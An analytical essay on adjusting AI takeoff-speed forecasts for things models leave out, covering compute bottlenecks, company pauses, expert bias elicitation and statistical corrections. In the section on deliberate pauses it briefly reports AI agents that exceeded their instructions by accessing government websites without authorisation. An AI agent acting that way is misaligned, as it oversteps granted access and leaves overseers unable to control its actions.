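C is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ is (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, so ρ is negative when they are complements. If ρ is negative and C stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace of progress approaches 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this limit is 2⁵, so progress could never exceed 32 times today's pace, regardless of the number or ability of researchers. Davidson and Houlden's model of software progress assumes ρ = 0,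 where there is no ceiling.

Epoch AI had argued for a much stronger bottleneck. It used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which puts ρ at about −0.4 and the ceiling at about 6. Davidson had heard of other economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

Davidson expects AI research to be less constrained than a factory. Economists usually measure the short-term effects of changing the ratio of labour to capital by a factor of about two. A software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude, and fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research around scarce computers within weeks. The economic estimates also cover adding workers but not making them cleverer. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best rather than its median.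 Their median answer was six times.

Davidson gives more weight to how implausible the low maximum speeds are. After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, such as running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, he finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This leads him to a most likely range for ρ of −0.2 to 0. The range is based on his judgement of what the answer should look like rather than on a measurement, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

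Within that range, Davidson says, the bottleneck makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That may be how it looks on a graph covering many orders of magnitude, but the same formula gives differences that would matter to a takeoff forecast much sooner:

| Labour, relative to today | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
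| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |

With a thousand times today's labour, a ρ of −0.2 cuts the pace from 32 to 10 times today's, a correction factor of about 3 for that stage. It also weakens the feedback loop, because 1% more labour would then raise the pace by only 0.2%, compared with 0.5% today. The returns to software research, r, fall in the same proportion, so an r of 1.2 would drop to about 0.5 and progress would slow.

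The factor of 3 should not be applied to the initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model. Their scenario starts with 900 times the labour, for which the formula gives a pace of about 10 at ρ = −0.2, and their median initial speed-up is already lower, at 8. The bottleneck would show up later, as a failure to accelerate further.

Davidson replies that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same computers, so both inputs grow. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson disagrees because training runs have grown so fast that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

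### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

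Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried the sceptic's assumption that researchers need experiments near the scale of their company's largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

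For a thousandfold increase in labour, Davidson's formula gives about 330 times today's pace with the elasticity estimate of 2.58, and no speed-up with the estimate of zero. The pace at ρ = 0 is 32 times today's, so the correction factor is about 0.1 with the first estimate and 32 with the second. Davidson and Houlden's assumption lies between the two estimates, so it isn't certain that leaving out this bottleneck makes takeoff look too fast.

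Neither estimate is reliable enough to use directly. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed it, which should not have happened if its assumptions were right. Calculating the price of compute differently also lowers the first estimate to 0.89. That would make the inputs weak complements, with a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace, although the standard error of 0.10 doesn't exclude an elasticity of 1.

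More recent evidence counts against an elasticity of zero. Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI at 1.7-fold in November 2026, so the maximum speed-up must be at least that large. In Davidson's formula, that requires an elasticity above about 0.4. Most of the disagreement remains, because an elasticity of 0.5 would still cap progress at twice the old pace.

Narrowing the estimate further would require knowing whether improvements discovered on small models carry over to large ones, which Josephson, in *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls a key crux. Theorists have not settled the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as one possible bottleneck among several, along with data, human labour and the compute for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can take over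 human research tasks and leaves the other roles of compute to future work.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware, despite bottlenecks. Until there are better measurements, a forecaster could put most weight on his range for ρ and some on values above and below it.

### Deliberate pauses

Pauses are easier to measure, because AI companies began making them in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its safeguards after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes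 a later pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Frontier training resumed without internet access.

The two pauses total about 25 days in roughly three months. If OpenAI had made no progress on those days and kept pausing at that rate, its work would take about 1.4 times as long. That is an upper limit, because the pauses covered only part of its research and rivals could continue. As one-off events, the same pauses would add at most 7% to a one-year takeoff. Beaumont also reports that OpenAI postponed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but a late release hardly affects a takeoff measured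 by what AI can do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days per model generation, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the proposal with the AI Futures Model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. If superintelligence is six model generations away, as Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic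 is willing to pace the frontier*, adding up six 14-day waits gives 84 days, more than twice the simulated delay.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The takeoff between these milestones would lengthen only by the difference, roughly 1.5 to 3 months. He also estimates that delaying the initial large-scale training of a new model by six weeks, while other research continues, would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both analyses use the AI Futures Model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

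The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company will stop some of its most valuable work for about two weeks when something goes wrong, but they are a poor guide to what companies would do during takeoff. Incidents could be more frightening by then, which would favour longer pauses. But if progress were ten times as fast as today, a two-week pause would give up nearly five months of progress at today's rate, so companies afraid of losing the lead would find it harder to stop. The 60 to 90 days are still only a proposal, and Amodei opposes a general pause. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement.

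It helps to estimate the chance of a pause separately from its length. For instance, a forecaster might give a 50% chance to no meaningful pause, 40% to a pause of a few months and 10% to a pause of several years. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone starting from them should add the whole effect of a possible pause.

### Asking experts for a range

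There is even less evidence about the size of most other omissions, so experts have to estimate it. Medical statisticians have a procedure for this, which Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) applied in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* to eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial, and several used doses or populations other than those British policymakers cared about.

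Turner and colleagues first wrote down the exact question they wanted to answer, then described an ideal version of each study, as its researchers would have run it without flaws. They compared the real study with the ideal one to find internal biases, such as patients dropping out, and the ideal study with the question to find external biases, such as the wrong dose. The same division works for takeoff models. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a missing compute bottleneck would be an internal flaw, whereas pauses and growing hardware are external differences between the model's scenario and the real world.

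The assessors agree on a checklist of possible biases, then work alone. For each bias, they rate the possible severity in either direction as none, low, medium or high. They then mark a 67% range, meaning one they think is twice as likely to contain the true effect as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose 67% because people are better at judging ranges of moderate certainty than very wide ones. They treat each range as covering one standard deviation on either side of the mean of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then pool the assessors' distributions.

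In one Swedish study, the injection appeared to cut the odds of developing antibodies to 0.24 times their usual level, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 1.10. Correcting for the biases that don't depend on how well the injection works raised the estimate to 0.39 and the top of the interval to 3.04. Across all eight studies, the full correction moved the combined estimate only from 0.28 to 0.25 but almost tripled the variance. A forecaster who corrects a takeoff model for many uncertain omissions should likewise expect a modest shift and a much wider distribution.

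Another item on the checklist is whether each bias depends on the size of the effect under study. For takeoff, this means checking whether the correction factor depends on how long takeoff lasts. Turner and colleagues call a bias additive when it adds a constant on the logarithmic scale, so for takeoff an additive bias corresponds to a constant factor, not a fixed delay in months.

Turner and colleagues recommend that assessors judge biases without knowing a study's results, where possible. This matters at least as much for takeoff, because an expert who privately expects a five-year takeoff and sees a model's median of 2.9 years can work backwards to a correction factor of 1.7 and then find omissions to justify it. It would be better to describe the model and ask experts how large each omitted effect is before showing them the model's output, although most takeoff experts already know the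 published figures.

Later applications changed who judges the biases. *Dietary energy density and adiposity* used five assessors with quantitative training for internal biases and five with knowledge of the subject for external ones. That division would suit takeoff estimates well, since economists may know more about bottlenecks and people who have worked at AI companies may know more about pauses. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* brought 12 assessors together for a day, because experts find the task difficult and may need a facilitator to answer questions.

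Pooling works less well when experts fall into opposing camps. The four assessors in the Swedish study did not differ dramatically, but on experiment compute, one camp expects hardly any bottleneck and another expects progress to stall. An average of the two would describe a moderate bottleneck that neither camp expects. It is better to keep two separate distributions and give each a probability.

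### From a range to a correction factor

Once an expert has given a 67% range for an omission, the conversion takes two lines:

central correction factor = √(lowest × highest)

spread = √(highest ÷ lowest)

Suppose an expert thinks that pauses would add between one and nine months to a takeoff. For a one-year takeoff, this multiplies the length by a factor of 1.08 to 1.75. The central factor is about 1.38, and one standard deviation multiplies or divides it by about 1.27. For a ten-year takeoff, the central factor is only 1.04. A fixed delay therefore has to be converted to a factor separately for each simulated takeoff. Applying 1.38 to all of them would add nearly four years to the ten-year one.

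If an omission affects only part of the takeoff, its factor should apply only to the model's estimate of how long that part takes. For example, suppose a model predicts a one-year takeoff, but a shortage of experiment compute would triple the length of the last four months. The first eight months stay the same and the last four become twelve, so the takeoff lasts 20 months and the factor for the whole takeoff is about 1.7 rather than 3.

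A range can also include values on both sides of 1 when an expert isn't sure which way an omission shifts the estimate. A range from 0.8 to 1.5 has a central factor of 1.1 and a spread of 1.37, so it mostly widens the corrected distribution.

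## Calculating the corrected distribution

A corrected forecast of the true takeoff time T combines two uncertain quantities, the model's takeoff time M and the discrepancy D, which is the logarithm of the correction factor:

log T = log M + D

If D doesn't depend on M, both the means and the variances add (the variance is the square of the standard deviation):

mean of log T = mean of log M + mean of D

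variance of log T = variance of log M + variance of D

Engineers do much the same for simulations of physical systems such as blood flow. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review of their methods, treats the discrepancy as an unknown quantity alongside the model's inputs. Engineers can compare predictions with measurements and see from a pattern in the errors that the model needs a discrepancy term. Takeoff forecasters have no such measurements, so they must choose the distribution of D by judgement, for instance from the ranges that experts give.

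### A correction that can only lengthen takeoff

If a forecaster is sure that an omission makes the model overstate speed, but not by how much, then D cannot be negative. The simplest distribution with this property is the half-normal, which is a bell curve centred on zero with its left half folded onto its right. It has a single parameter, the scale s. There is a 68% chance that D is less than s and a 95% chance that it is less than 2s. With s = 0.5, the correction factor has a 68% chance of being below 1.6 and a 95% chance of being below 2.7.

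The half-normal distribution has these properties:

mean of D = s√(2/π) ≈ 0.80s

variance of D = s²(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.36s²

The half-normal has a positive mean, but its most likely value of D is zero. It therefore suits an omission that might turn out not to matter, such as a deployment delay that companies find ways around, but gives too much weight to small effects when an omission almost certainly lengthens takeoff by at least 30%. A forecaster with an expert's 67% range can skip the half-normal and use the logarithm of the central factor as the mean of D and the logarithm of the spread as its standard deviation.

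The 2023 simulation of the Full Takeoff Model has 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 0.8, 2.9 and 12.5 years. The correction with s = 0.5 starts by fitting a bell curve to the natural logarithms of these results. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is (ln 12.5 − ln 0.8)/2.56, or about 1.07, and the variance is about 1.15. The centre is ln 2.9, or about 1.06.

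Correcting for the omission adds 0.40 to the centre and 0.09 to the variance. The corrected distribution has a centre of 1.46, a variance of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 1.11. Converting back from logarithms gives a median of 4.3 years, a 10th percentile of 1.0 years and a 90th percentile of 18 years. One year has a logarithm of zero, which was 0.99 standard deviations below the old centre and is 1.31 below the new one, so the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year falls from 16% to 9%.

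Other values of s give these results:

| Scale s | 68% chance that the factor is below | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of takeoff within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1 | 0.7 years | 2.9 years | 11.5 years | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.9 years | 3.5 years | 14 years | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 years | 4.3 years | 18 years | 9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.3 years | 6.4 years | 31 years | 7% |

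These figures are approximate for two reasons. The simulation's results are not exactly a bell curve, so the top row gives 0.7 and 11.5 years instead of the published 0.8 and 12.5. Adding a half-normal to a bell curve also produces a slightly lopsided distribution, but the table is calculated from a symmetric one. At s = 0.5 this changes the median by less than 1%. At s = 1 the exact median is 6.3 years and the chance of a takeoff within a year is 6%. For much larger values of s the symmetric approximation fails because it allows the correction factor to drop below 1.

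A forecaster with access to the simulated runs can avoid both approximations by multiplying each run's takeoff time by e^(s|z|), where z is drawn separately for each run from a standard normal distribution. The percentiles of the resulting times are the corrected forecast. For a fixed delay, such as six months, the forecaster can add the delay to each run's takeoff time instead of multiplying.

### Shift, spread and length of the list

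Turner and colleagues point out that correcting for a bias of known size only requires shifting the estimate, while correcting for one of unknown size also requires widening the interval. In the takeoff example, nearly all the change comes from the shift. A known correction factor of 1.49, which has the same average effect on the logarithm as s = 0.5, would give percentiles of 1.1, 4.3 and 17 years. Uncertainty about the omission hardly widens the interval because the model's own inputs are already so uncertain.

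The model's inputs can matter more than the correction. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report includes a second simulation that assumes full automation needs less training computation, with a median of 10³¹ operations using 2020 algorithms instead of 10³⁶. Its median takeoff is 1.7 years. Correcting that with s = 0.5 gives 2.5 years, which is still shorter than the main simulation's uncorrected 2.9 years. The second simulation also moves the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2034. Since Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers well before either date, the second simulation is probably the better starting point.

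When several omissions are independent, the means and variances of their discrepancies add. An omission that makes the model's speed estimate too low has a discrepancy with a negative mean. If one omission makes the estimate too high and another makes it too low, both with s = 0.5, the means cancel and the median stays at 2.9 years. The variances still add, so the chance of a takeoff within a year rises from 16% to 18%.

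Adding up many one-sided omissions can produce an implausibly large correction. Five of them, each with s = 0.5, would multiply the median by 7.4 and turn 2.9 years into 21. A forecaster could make the correction as large as they like by lengthening the list. Someone who splits "deployment delays" into "legal delays" and "technical delays" should therefore divide the original s between them, so that the total shift stays the same. It also helps to check whether the total is believable. Omissions that interact need a different treatment, because their factors don't simply multiply.

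### Davidson's own adjustment

Davidson adjusted the results of his simulation by eye in 2023, and his final forecast looks nothing like the ones in the table above:

| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's forecast | Forecast divided by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 0.4 |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years | 1.0 |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years | 1.3 |
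| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years | 1.6 |

Davidson's 10th percentile for takeoff length fell from 0.8 to 0.3 years after the correction, while his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 to 20 years. No one-sided correction could produce both changes. If omissions can only lengthen takeoff, every simulated run stays the same or gets longer, so the 10th percentile cannot fall. Likewise, a correction that only shortened takeoff could not raise the 90th percentile.

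Davidson generally lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% to allow for delays in using AI for AI research, the time people take to move to new tasks, and chores such as gathering data. He also added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because a sudden jump in capability could carry AI across even a large gap very quickly. He put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level at about 6%, where "substantial" means more than ten years of progress at previous rates in one go.

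A rough reconstruction assigns 10% of the probability to jumps that finish takeoff within a year and multiplies all the simulated times in the other 90% by 1.3. Without the jumps, the median would be 3.8 years. The jumps lower it to about 3.2 years, close to the original median. The chance of a takeoff within a year is about 20%, and the 90th percentile is about 14 years.

Davidson's forecast is wider than that. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his post about the research, gives a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, and his 90th percentile is 20 years rather than 14. He may have been allowing for something beyond his two stated changes, or the difference may just reflect the limits of adjusting by eye. He called the probabilities "not robust" and said he would probably find them unreasonable in hindsight. They are still a useful example, because he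 raised the chance of a very fast takeoff by more than half and made a very slow one more likely too, yet a forecaster who compared only the medians would conclude that he thought the omissions didn't matter.

Davidson's adjustment covers only ordinary testing and gradual release, and leaves out unusually large efforts to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months out of caution. Someone who starts from his final forecast should therefore add the effect of long pauses, but shouldn't correct again for ordinary deployment delays.

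### Combining the model with other evidence

So far, the corrected forecast depends entirely on one model. Most forecasters also have other evidence about takeoff speed, such as how long past technologies took to spread or how long AI took to go from amateur to champion at board games. The more uncertain the model's estimate is, the more this evidence should count.

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) illustrates the principle with beer ratings. The website BeerAdvocate ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with ten five-star reviews would score 4.33, halfway between its own average and the site's, whereas one with a thousand such reviews would score almost 5.

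GiveWell, which evaluates charities, wanted a similar rule for estimates of how much good a donation does. It asked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to work out the formula for a prior belief and an estimate that both follow bell curves. The combined mean is the average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. On the logarithmic scale, the weight on a takeoff model is:

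w = (1/model variance) ÷ (1/model variance + 1/prior variance)

log of combined median = w × log of model median + (1 − w) × log of prior median

The combined variance is 1 divided by the sum of the two inverse variances, so it is smaller than either of the originals.

GiveWell's formula assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A takeoff model with a one-sided omission breaks that assumption, so the correction has to come before the combination. As an invented example, take an outside prior centred on 8 years with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, which puts 80% of the probability between 2.2 and 29 years. Combining it with the 2023 simulation gives:

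| Scale s of the omission | Corrected model median | Weight on the model | Combined median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 2.9 years | 47% | 5.0 years |
| 0.25 | 3.5 years | 46% | 5.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 45% | 6.1 years |
| 1 | 6.4 years | 40% | 7.3 years |

With s = 0.5, the omission multiplies the model's median by about 1.5 but the combined median by only 1.2. The model has a little under half the weight, so the combined median shifts a little under half as much. Applying the model's full factor to the combined 5.0 years would give 7.4 years, which is too long. The outside evidence doesn't need the correction, provided it comes from real events, because the spread of past technologies already included all the delays that the model leaves out.

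The choice of 8 years affects the final answer much more than it affects the size of the change. If the prior is centred on 3 years, the correction moves the combined median from 3.0 to 3.5 years, again a factor of 1.2. The forecaster's confidence in the prior affects the size of the change more. With a prior centred on 8 years but twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, the model has over three-quarters of the weight, and the correction moves the combined median from 3.6 to 5.0 years, a factor of nearly 1.4. GiveWell admits that it is hard to justify any particular prior formally, because it isn't clear which past cases make a fair comparison, and this is at least as true of takeoff.

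### Why an uncertain omission costs the model weight

The weight on the model falls as s rises because the omission makes the model's answer less precise. Medical statisticians use the same idea when they combine studies of different quality. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes one scheme that gives a randomised trial a quality weight of 1, a study based on registry data 0.5, and a series of individual cases 0.2. Turner and colleagues instead calculate the weight as the share of a study's variance that doesn't come from bias. By that measure, the Full Takeoff Model with s = 0.5 would have a quality weight of 1.15/1.24, or 93%.

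Correcting for an omission removes a larger share of a model's weight when the model is more precise. In Turner and colleagues' review of a treatment for pregnant women, the largest study gave the most precise results, and correcting for additive biases almost doubled its standard error. The same omission that reduces the Full Takeoff Model's weight by 7% would halve the weight of a takeoff model with a standard deviation of only 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. A model's output ranges are often narrow because the modeller fixed many inputs, so narrow ranges are a poor reason to trust it over a model with wide ones.

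An omission can also move the combined forecast when nobody knows its direction. For example, missing data on how AI improves software might add a variance of 0.64 to the model's output without changing its median. The weight on the model would then fall from 47% to 36%. Because the outside prior is centred on a longer takeoff, the combined median would rise from 5.0 to 5.6 years. With a prior centred on one year, the same omission would shorten the forecast.

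The formula may badly understate the chance of a very fast takeoff because it treats the model and the prior as independent measurements of the same thing. It therefore gives little probability to any outcome that is unlikely under either one. With s = 0.5, the corrected model gives a 9% chance of a takeoff within a year and the prior gives 2%, but the combination gives only 0.8%. The model and the prior may not be independent, since people who set outside priors have often read the takeoff models, and the priors and the models may depend on the same guesses about AI progress.

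A forecaster who doubts that the two sources are independent, or suspects that one of them is wrong, can average the probabilities. Equal weights would give a 6% chance of a takeoff within a year, down from 9% before the correction. The choice between averaging and GiveWell's formula therefore matters more here than the omission does. Averaging is safer when the sources disagree strongly, and GiveWell's formula is better when they are separate but noisy estimates that roughly agree.

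### Omissions that a forecast already includes

If a forecaster already knew that a model ignores deployment delays and has allowed for them, reading about the omission again is no reason to change the forecast.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) shows from the laws of probability that if someone has fully specified their beliefs, the average of what they expect to believe after seeing new evidence must equal what they believe now. Thinking about evidence that might arrive therefore can't by itself justify a change. For instance, suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to a long pause during takeoff, and a law requiring one has a 10% chance of passing. The forecaster's estimate would rise to 85% if the law passes and fall to 35% if it fails. The average is 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 35% = 40%. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the same balance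 between a small chance of strong evidence in one direction and a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

A forecaster who expects critics to keep finding new delays should lengthen the forecast now by the amount they expect those delays to add, and adjust it again only when the findings differ from what they expected. If the forecast already includes a correction factor of 1.2 for deployment delays and better evidence puts the factor at 1.5, the further correction is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

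Davidson applied this rule to his own inputs. His simulation discards samples that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, and draws new ones. He didn't redraw the amount of computation needed for full automation, because he had taken that input from *Bio Anchors*, an earlier report on AI timelines. Its distribution already accounted for transformative AI not seeming close, so redrawing the input would have counted the same observation twice.

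The rule applies to people who have fully specified their beliefs, and few forecasters have. Metodiev and colleagues note that if contemplating possible evidence gives a reason to change a belief, the original specification must have been faulty or incomplete. Someone can know that a model has no deployment delays and still anchor on its median of 2.9 years. Changing the forecast then corrects a mistake and is justified even without new evidence.

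Forecasters can check whether they have already allowed for the omitted delays by imagining they learned that the model had included them all along. If they would then expect a shorter takeoff, their forecast already accounts for the delays and needs no further correction. If their forecast wouldn't change, it relies on the model's estimate without adjusting for the delays and still needs the correction.

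### Allowing for flaws nobody has listed

A half-normal correction covers only the omissions that a forecaster can name, so unknown flaws need a separate allowance.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in safety reports on events that could kill billions of people. A report that gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is really giving the chance if its argument is sound. To find the overall probability, they write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

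P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

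To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues ask whether the background theory is adequate, whether the particular model is adequate if the theory is, and whether the calculations are correct. For a takeoff model, the theory is that the economics of human research also applies to AI research, the model is a particular set of feedback loops and bottlenecks, and the computer code does the calculations. If a forecaster gives these probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99, the chance that all three are sound is their product, about 80%.

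The forecaster then needs a distribution for the other 20%. One cautious choice is to keep the corrected median of 4.3 years but raise the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale from 1.11 to 2, since a failed model says little about how long takeoff will last. The mixture has the same median but more extreme outcomes:

| Takeoff time | Corrected model alone | With a 20% chance that the model has failed |
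|---|---|---|
| Under one month | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Under one year | 9% | 12% |
| Over 50 years | 1.4% | 3.3% |

Allowing for model failure multiplies the chance of a takeoff within a month by about 25, but the chance of one within a year by only 1.3. Ord and colleagues make the same point about catastrophes, that model failure matters most where the model gives an extremely low probability. They explain that correcting an unknown flaw could generally lower a probability as easily as raise it, but when the probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The median takeoff time could move just as easily in either direction, so the mixture leaves it at 4.3 years.

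Two of Ord and colleagues' historical examples involve omissions that turned out to be one-sided. One is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. That is 2.5 times the middle of their range. A half-normal correction with s = 0.5 would have assigned about a 7% chance to an error at least that large.

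Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion years, more than 100 times his upper limit. The same half-normal would have assigned almost no probability to an error of that size. A mixture with a wide second part would have assigned some probability to a much older Earth, though it wouldn't have predicted the modern figure either.

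People disagree about how freely to adjust an estimate for the chance that the model behind it is wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a chance of winning above 999,999,999 in a billion, and argues for far less confidence than that. *Advancing Certainty* objects that nobody should invent a probability that a model is wrong. It argues that such a doubt needs reasons, like any other belief, and that the model itself should include it.

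The objection is a good reason not to choose 20% arbitrarily. But Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is flawed, because that takes a further argument from outside it. Forecasters have some outside evidence about takeoff models, such as the 2026 research speed-up, which was very unlikely under the AI Futures Model. One such surprise doesn't show how often takeoff models fail, but it makes a failure rate of one in a thousand hard to defend.

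The 20% in the mixture should cover only errors that would remain after correcting everything on the list. If the forecaster has already used s to correct for deployment delays, for example, P(not A) shouldn't also include the chance that the model fails because of those delays.

A second model can reduce the chance of an undetected failure if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If two models each have a 20% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. Takeoff models are far from independent, because many use the same equations from growth economics and the same estimates of software progress. If those equations are wrong for AI research, agreement between the models is only weak evidence that they are right.

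## Correcting parameters estimated from past data

The corrections so far assume that the model has the best possible inputs and that only its structure is incomplete. But modellers often estimate inputs by fitting the incomplete model to past data, so the estimates already include part of the effect of whatever the model leaves out.

Suppose a delivery company plans routes with a model that contains only distances and an average speed. The company estimates the speed from last year's trips and gets 25 kilometres an hour, which already includes the time drivers spent at traffic lights. A planner who notices that the model has no traffic lights and adds ten minutes to each trip counts that delay twice. On a motorway with no lights, the model already overestimates the trip time, and the extra ten minutes increase the error.

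Takeoff models face this problem mainly through r, the returns to software research, because Davidson and Houlden start from past progress to estimate it.

### Model output, discrepancy and noise

Statisticians call the fitting of a model's parameters to observations calibration. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, complained that modellers usually did this ad hoc and then made predictions with whatever values fitted. Their own method keeps track of the remaining uncertainty about the parameters, and it also tries to correct errors that persist at even the best-fitting values. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes the formulation as:

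observation = model output + discrepancy + noise

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions of the observation, θ for the model's parameters and ε for random measurement error. The discrepancy δ is the systematic gap between the model and reality, which can vary with x. Without δ, the fitting procedure treats the whole gap as random noise, so it adjusts θ to shrink it. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) describes this as forcing the parameters to compensate for structural bias.

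The discrepancy in takeoff time is the same idea on a logarithmic scale. The documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator treats the discrepancy as independent of the model's best inputs. But a parameter fitted without δ is generally not the best input, because it already contains some of the discrepancy.

Whether that matters depends on the parameter. A tuning parameter has no meaning outside the model, so its best value is whichever one fits. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) aims to estimate such values. A physical parameter, such as the strength of gravity, has a true value that might be useful elsewhere. The returns to software research are closer to a physical parameter. Davidson and Houlden take r from years when computing power was growing and use it in a scenario where computing power stays constant, so a value that merely fits the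 past could mislead them.

### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied the problem with a simple machine that turns effort, x, into work. Without friction, each unit of effort would produce 0.65 units of work. The model leaves friction out and calculates the work as θx. In reality friction takes a growing share, so the output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which is 17% below the frictionless figure at x = 4. The task is to recover the true value of θ, 0.65, from noisy measurements.

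O'Hagan fitted the frictionless model to different amounts of data from three ranges of effort, with these results (standard deviations in brackets):

| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
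| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

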